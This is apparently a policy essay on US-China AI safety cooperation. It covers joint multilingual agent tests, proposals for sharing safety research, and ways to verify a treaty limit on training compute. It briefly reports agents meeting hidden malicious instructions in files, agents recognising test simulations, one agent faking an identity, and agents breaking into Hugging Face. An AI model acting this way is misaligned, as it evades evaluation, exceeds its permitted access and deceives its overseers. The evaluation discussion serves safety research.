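| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One open-weight model on mathematics, reading and 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
| Later in 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Agents facing fraud, leaks of private information and hacking tasks |

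The first exercise showed that honest testers can easily get different results from the same model. Three teams gave Llama 3.1 the same primary-school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American team measured 96.4% correct answers and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams compared their code and logs and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how the software picked out the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the American team scored the model at 82.7 and the British team at 73.3, largely because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model.

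That 9.4-point difference for one model is four times the gap between DeepSeek's and Anthropic's newest models on LiveBench. American and Chinese testers could therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous without either side lying. To find out why, they would have to show each other their code and logs, which is more than an exchange of best practices usually involves. They could do this without revealing much if they practised on an open-weight model, of which China has many.

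*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise as an attempt to build a better shared way to test models across many languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) shows that the exercise covered both Mandarin and Cantonese.

The third exercise is the most relevant to human control. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but either led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction or could go wrong if the agent was careless. An agent passed if it refused the crime, ignored the hidden instruction, or did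 the innocent job safely. The larger agent passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. These scores are rough because each agent attempted the tasks only once in each language, and some failures came from faulty tools or translations.

The testers also used two other models to judge the agents' behaviour. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models' judgements differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were too strict. If the United States and China agreed on a test but used software to mark it, they might get different results simply because they worked in different languages.

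In at least seven cases in English, an agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation. One of these agents created a false identity and used it to apply for an official number, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan said that agents that recognise tests would be a good subject for technical exchange, as would ways to build test environments that really contain an agent. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding either side, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

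An institute can take part in a joint test and still have little say in it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in the three exercises. The leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them and scored them by its own method. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running a model either, so wealth does not fully explain the division of work. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. China would certainly want one, and a joint test that offered it only translation and marking would probably fail.

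In 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended two Chinese institutions as partners for evaluations: Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It described another laboratory, Peng Cheng, as less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military.

The network's methods are open to all of them. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers matters such as choosing a test, keeping logs and making results comparable. The network's Canadian member recommends publishing methods as fully as possible but withholding dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons. American officials could begin the exchange Bessent described by asking Chinese engineers to try the guidance and report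 what doesn't work.

### Publish, talk or trade

The Center for American Progress makes the boldest of three proposals for sharing safety knowledge. It wants both governments to declare alignment and control research a public good and commit to publishing the latest results. It would start with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident, where Chinese officials could ask questions. The center cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that honestly showing what Americans have observed and what they are doing about it is a powerful way to influence China.

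Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, prefer regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies. The experts would compare ways of testing for a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable answers that could damage critical infrastructure. They would also discuss how to keep models within safe environments. Neither side would have to give anything up in return for what it learned, and the talks would exclude export controls. The experts could discuss the security of open-weight models as a shared technical problem, but not to press China to stop releasing them.

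Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed in May 2026 that the two countries exchange methods for evaluating models, reporting incidents, detecting deepfakes and tracing the origin of content, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. She asks for reciprocity, and under her proposal China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessment or compliance systems that the United States had defined alone. She also objects to using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

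Her worry has some basis. On 14 May, the day her comments appeared, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He also said he did not think the two countries would be having the discussions if China were ahead. He may have been speaking mainly to Americans, but a Chinese official who heard this would expect to be lectured rather than treated as a partner in an exchange.

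The proposals differ most in what happens if the other side contributes nothing. The Center for American Progress would have Americans publish some of their work anyway. An expert who learned nothing at the Brookings meetings would have lost little except time, though agencies would eventually stop sending good people. Cai's principle would justify ending the exchange.

Strict reciprocity would be hard to apply because American laboratories have done more work on testing for loss of control. Requiring one method in return for each one shared would either slow the Americans down or encourage the Chinese to offer methods of little value. It makes more sense to give both sides the same rights to propose tests, run them on their own computers, and publish their findings without the other's permission. Adan and colleagues recommend similar conditions for the network's weaker members, and these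 conditions would answer Cai's main complaint without requiring equal contributions. Chinese support for such work extends beyond Cai. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) also calls for joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing.

Some of this exchange happens without governments. Bucknall and colleagues found that American AI safety researchers have co-authored more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. A government programme would therefore add most by sharing what universities cannot, such as methods that companies or security agencies keep to themselves.

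### Theft and one-sided publication

Many Americans would object that China already takes what it wants. Bessent told Congress in September that distillation is "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The Center for American Progress also accuses Beijing of a long record of taking foreign inventions, so it limits its proposal to alignment and control.

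The accusation is a good argument against giving Chinese testers an unreleased model. It is a weaker argument against publishing a test, because nobody can distill a model from a description of how to check it. Methods that keep agents reliable fall between these two cases, since companies would gladly copy them. Developers could decide case by case whether to share a method, based on whether it mainly reveals or restrains bad behaviour or mainly improves the product, though many methods will do both.

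The Center for American Progress argues that Americans might benefit from publishing their safety research even if the Chinese published none, because Chinese companies could build the research into their open-weight models and lose control of them less often. Better control also makes agents easier to sell, so the Center goes too far when it claims that better control is not a long-term competitive advantage. Its argument for publishing still holds if the gain in safety outweighs the help to a competitor.

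The game with invented numbers illustrates that calculation. Suppose both governments are racing at medium risk, with a 12% chance of losing control, and each has a 50% chance of taking the lead. One of them can publish a method that cuts the risk to 11% but helps its rival. With the game's original values, publishing is worthwhile if the government's own chance of taking the lead stays above about 42%. If it thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as losing control, that chance must stay above 49.4%. A government that fears losing this much will therefore withhold almost any useful method, even one that would make its own people safer.

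### Safety methods that help censors

A Chinese partner in AI testing may also be part of the system of political control. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, checks models for violent content and gender bias, but also for offences against "public order and morality". It also appears to test whether a model demands rights for itself, which is more relevant to loss of control. An American engineer who helped improve the platform might not know which of these tests the work would improve.

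Of the four items, interpretability would probably be the most useful to censors, because a method that finds where a model stores its knowledge of nerve gas could probably also find its knowledge of the Tiananmen crackdown and help someone remove it. Cai's list raises a similar problem, since a technique that traces a fake video to its source could also trace a genuine one to the dissident who filmed it.

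Refusing to discuss interpretability with Chinese scientists would not solve this, since researchers publish much of the work and Chinese laboratories can do their own. Giving a method privately to a Chinese ministry would help only the censors, but if Americans published it, people elsewhere could also use it to look for political censorship hidden in Chinese open-weight models, including the kind that some companies tried and failed to remove from DeepSeek's.

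## A verified limit on the pace of AI development

Unlike warnings and shared tests, a limit on the pace of AI development would take away some of each country's freedom to build whatever AI it likes. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing or staging development so that safety measures can keep up. Two rivals could do this together only if each could verify that the other was holding back. Washington and Beijing have no such agreement, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that their dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

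### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day, and the software developer Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

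The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is AI research done by AI, which they feared could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the employees' letter as a request to prepare, which is more accurate than Gold's (2026) description of it, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, as a call to slow the pace. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign it.

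Anthropic welcomed the letter and said the tools should include the ability to slow development "so society can prepare". In June it had said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. OpenAI agreed that pacing might become necessary and hoped to contribute, alongside other laboratories, to work led by the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training.

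Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down a little more in the autumn. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027 so that it could improve security and alignment first. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company will try waiting 14 days after finishing a frontier model before using it to make the next one more capable. OpenAI disclosed in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost". It complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

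These delays are short, and each company set its own terms, but OpenAI's complaint is also relevant to governments. If neither of two companies in San Francisco, under the same laws and courts, can tell whether the other is being careful, two hostile governments will find it much harder.

### Two refusals that support each other

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* quotes him on 8 September saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away. In the game of racing and restraint, a government that hates losing this much will hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too.

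Beijing has its own reasons for rejecting a slowdown. Asked on 14 September about American calls to slow frontier AI, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Senior Chinese advisers also rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's November essay. "Development is paramount," said Wen Gao, the laboratory director who co-wrote a 2021 paper on controlling artificial general intelligence. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

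Each side's refusal to slow down gives the other a reason to refuse. Bessent assumes that China would carry on alone, and Chinese officials confirm this whenever they reject a slowdown. When Americans combine warnings about AI with new chip restrictions, they confirm Beijing's assumption that they talk about safety to protect their lead. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that critics of AI might be playing into China's hands.

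Washington thus suspects that a slowdown would help China, and Beijing suspects that it would help the United States. Both can be right, because they have different slowdowns in mind. If only American companies slowed down, China would probably catch up within a year. If both countries stopped where they are, the United States would keep its lead. Under a common ceiling, both countries could build up to the same level, so China would catch up and then stop. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to like a common ceiling, and its blanket rejection is somewhat surprising.

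Neither government has publicly offered to slow its AI development if the other also slows down and allows checks. The Hong Kong forum did suggest one possible area of agreement. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and these are close to the systems Amodei wants to slow down.

### What a limit could apply to

The compute used to train a model is the simplest thing to limit. Developers can estimate it before they start, and large amounts require equipment that is hard to hide. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A framework that Anthropic published in June would apply to large developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Anthropic wants to move to thresholds based on what models can do, because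 the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

A limit could instead apply to automated AI research. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Regulators could extend the wait. A 90-day wait would double the time between generations of models if each took 90 days to build, but would add only about a quarter if each took a year, so the rule would have the most effect when AI was improving itself fastest. But compliance would be hard to check, because an agent doing forbidden research looks much like one doing permitted research. Anthropic, for example, will keep using new models for safety and security work during its 14-day wait.

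Limits on release are easier to check because anyone can see a new product. They matter most for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. But a company could go on using an unreleased model to build a stronger one.

Governments could also limit particular capabilities. OpenAI proposes a series of thresholds, and a developer could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold would mainly concern whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words.

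OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested capping how much frontier AI could improve each year. Perplexity would give negotiators a number for such a cap, which they lacked at the time. Two companies could compare their scores only if they used the same text and neither had trained on it. Perplexity also does not measure whether a model obeys. Xue Lan, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits, so a rule based on capabilities might take effect one model too late. A sensible agreement would probably use compute to decide which training runs need advance notice and tests, and capabilities to decide whether development may continue.

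### Methods of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four questions: whether developers trained and used their declared models as they claimed, whether those models pass the agreed tests, whether known data centres are also doing undeclared work, and whether there are any hidden data centres. A party that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were least able to answer.

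| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many advanced chips each country has, and who holds them | Purchases and stocks, including military ones | Partly, through company and public records |
| Declaring data centres | Where the chips are; satellites can check large sites | Targets for an attack | Partly: researchers map large sites, but the two governments do not exchange lists |
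| Checking what chips compute | Whether a site is training a model, and how large | Possibly code, data and model weights | Only as early features, experiments and designs |
| Inspections and interviews | Whether equipment and records match the declaration | Trade secrets and the layout of sites | For nuclear material, but not between these governments for AI |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | The informants, and sometimes unrelated secrets | In some companies and countries, but not for an AI treaty |
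| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Sources, if a government presents its evidence | Yes, without any agreement |

**Counting chips** is feasible because so few companies can make the best ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Beijing would also have to let inspectors into its own chip factories, since Chinese developers have begun to train models on Chinese chips.

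Chips already in use are harder to count. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

**Declaring data centres** would give each government a list to compare with satellite images. The main visible sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one study, software analysing satellite images recognised every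 data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. The sample is too small to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better.

**Checking what chips compute** is the least mature method. One approach uses a protected part of the chip to sign a record of the code it has run. Nvidia's H100 has such a feature, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that these features do not yet work across many chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Beijing would also have to trust a record signed by an American chip, and Pakistan's fear of a "kill switch" in American nuclear locks suggests that would be hard.

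Inspectors could instead attach their own equipment. Chips training a model together exchange data constantly, so a device on the network cables could record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device but gives only a schematic design. Inspectors could also use electrical sensors to look for the pattern of power use that training produces. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200, including recordings of training hidden inside the declared work of answering users. An experiment of this size is still very far from a test in a data centre whose owner is trying to deceive inspectors.

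Another check is to repeat part of the work. The developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, run them again on a computer both sides trust, and see whether the results match. If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would also add up the declared work and compare it with the capacity of the site, because spare capacity might be used for undeclared work. To protect secrets, a sealed computer could do the analysis and report only whether the developer passed.

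**Inspections** would let people count chips, check seals and cameras, and question engineers. They could include short-notice visits to undeclared buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes in less than a year. AI inspectors, which would read secret files and report only a verdict, might take one to four years. Both governments would have to trust these inspectors, even though distrust of AI led them to make the agreement.

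**Whistleblowers** are useful because a large secret project needs many people, and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting them with guarantees of asylum. But a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would take a grave risk, and an American who did the same might break secrecy laws. Whistleblowing will also become less reliable if AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

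National intelligence agencies can operate without the other country's permission, and both countries already spy on each other's AI. But an agency that finds a secret data centre may be unable to prove it exists without revealing its source, and spies looking for a hidden model may also steal it.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the methods that rely on people could start soon, but that determined cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Verification can also do harm by leaking secrets or concentrating power. A device that can stop a forbidden training run can also shut down a rival's industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

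### Hiding a training run of 10²⁷ operations

If two countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a country that cheated would need about 290,000 chips to reach that limit in 100 days. This assumes that each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in real training, or about 3.5×10²¹ operations over the 100 days.

The chips would cost about $9 billion at 2025 prices and make up 1.4% of the world's frontier AI chips. They would use about 290 megawatts, 29 times as much as the smallest site that satellites can reliably recognise. The project would also need builders, electricians, engineers and a large power supply. A government could hide any one of these signs fairly easily, but hiding all of them for long enough to build the site and train the model would be very hard.

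The check weakens every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The table shows how the example would change if that continued and chips did not improve.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
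|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3×10²⁶ | 96,000 | 96 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7×10²⁵ | 11,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2×10²⁵ | 3,600 | 3.6 megawatts |

After about three years, the site would be close to the size at which satellites start to miss it. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The governments would have to lower the ceiling every year just to keep out the same models.

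Even without better algorithms, a cheater can reduce the number of chips it needs to about 79,000 by spreading the training over a year instead of 100 days.

The cheat could also scatter the chips. At 290 sites with 1,000 chips each, no building would stand out from the air. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange so much data, but engineers are finding ways to reduce the amount. A register of chips would still work, since 290,000 would be missing from their declared locations. Using more sites would also mean more landlords, deliveries and staff, any of which might reveal the project.

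Compute used to run models is harder to limit. Many models give better answers when they calculate for longer, so a country could respect the limit on training and still get much more from its models. It could also run thousands of agents to look for better algorithms. Training now often has a model attempt millions of problems and learn from the successful attempts, and power sensors may be unable to distinguish much of this from ordinary use. An agreement would miss a growing share of progress if it counted only the main training run, but extending it to all use would require inspections across much of the economy.

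### A treaty or a threat

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted one of the most complete treaties. It would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The United States and China would lead a coalition that located existing chips and tracked new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into more capable general AI, since better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limit on compute. People could keep using existing models. The treaty might last for decades, until scientists agreed that they knew how to build superintelligence safely.

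The ceiling is so low that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as it allows. The draft has to control such small groups of chips because, in the worked example, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, too few for satellites to detect. Sixteen chips would need almost five years for the same run.

Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set the ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with up to 100,000 chips. Such a site would need more than nine months to break the higher limit, but only about seven hours to break MIRI's. An easily verified limit may therefore be too high to prevent a disaster, and verifying a low enough limit may be nearly impossible unless inspectors find almost every chip.

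The ban on research is the most controversial part of the draft. Americans could challenge it as a restriction on free speech, and governments would have to monitor thousands of scientists who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but point out that governments already restrict some nuclear research. They also admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, and propose starting with transparency and moving to the full treaty in stages.

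*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, relies on threats instead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that seems about to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Each state would therefore hesitate to seek such dominance. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

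This scheme needs much less trust than a treaty, and neither government has to admit that it is slowing down. But it depends on rivals knowing when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a data centre training a decisive model may look the same as one training a better chatbot. A government might have to choose between acting on suspicion, which could start a war between nuclear powers, and waiting for proof that might come too late. Sabotage might also achieve little, because developers keep copies of their models and many engineers already know the algorithms. And because the threat is aimed at a state that is winning, it does little to stop two evenly matched states from both losing control.

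The two approaches overlap, since MIRI's draft treaty also allows its members to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project if diplomacy and sanctions fail. The treaty would add an agreed limit and a chance to inspect before anyone attacked. Good verification would also make MAIM safer, because a state that could show what its data centres were doing would be less likely to lose one to a mistaken attack.

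### Who would gain from a limit

Bessent's objection remains powerful even if both governments sign. American employees publish open letters, talk to journalists and sue their employers. China's government controls the press and can punish leaks harshly, so it could probably hide a violation for longer. Equal rules might therefore favour the more secretive state. The United States would also lose more under a common ceiling, because it has a lead to give up. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would have this effect.

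One reply to Bessent's objection is that the American lead is shorter than it feels. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, which is a good argument against pausing alone and against expecting the lead to provide much time for safety work. Satellites and chip registers can also be used for verification in a closed society. If the ceiling is high, a secretive government would have to hide a very large project for months before it gained anything. The objection is much harder to answer if the ceiling is low.

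Limits might also entrench whoever is already ahead. US Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress that large laboratories must not have "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules meant to restrain them, Yeni Şafak reported. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Both suspect that leading companies want rules to keep out competitors.

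Rules can partly avoid this by applying only to the largest developers. Anthropic's June framework covers a company only if it passes the compute threshold and either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A compulsory wait between models would hurt the leaders more than the companies trying to catch up. But as algorithms improved, a fixed limit on compute would affect smaller developers, who could less easily afford audits.

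Other countries have a stronger complaint. MIRI's treaty would begin with a council of two, the United States and China, and would restrict everyone else's chips. India or France could fairly object that the countries that had raced to develop AI were now stopping others from doing the same. Scher and colleagues expect to add other powerful states to the council, and argue that having no limit would be worse because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is near and controllable enough for anyone to own. For everyone else, an expiry date, seats for other countries and guaranteed access to the best permitted models would be better protection. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could use much the same methods to check whether a country was sharing its best models.

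The two governments can test the tools before they settle these arguments. American and Chinese engineers could set up a few hundred chips in a third country and train an open-weight model on them. One team would try to hide extra training while the other tried to find it, and then they would switch roles. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment. Such a trial would not slow anyone's AI development, so neither Bessent's objection nor Beijing's would apply. It is also close to what the employees asked for in July.
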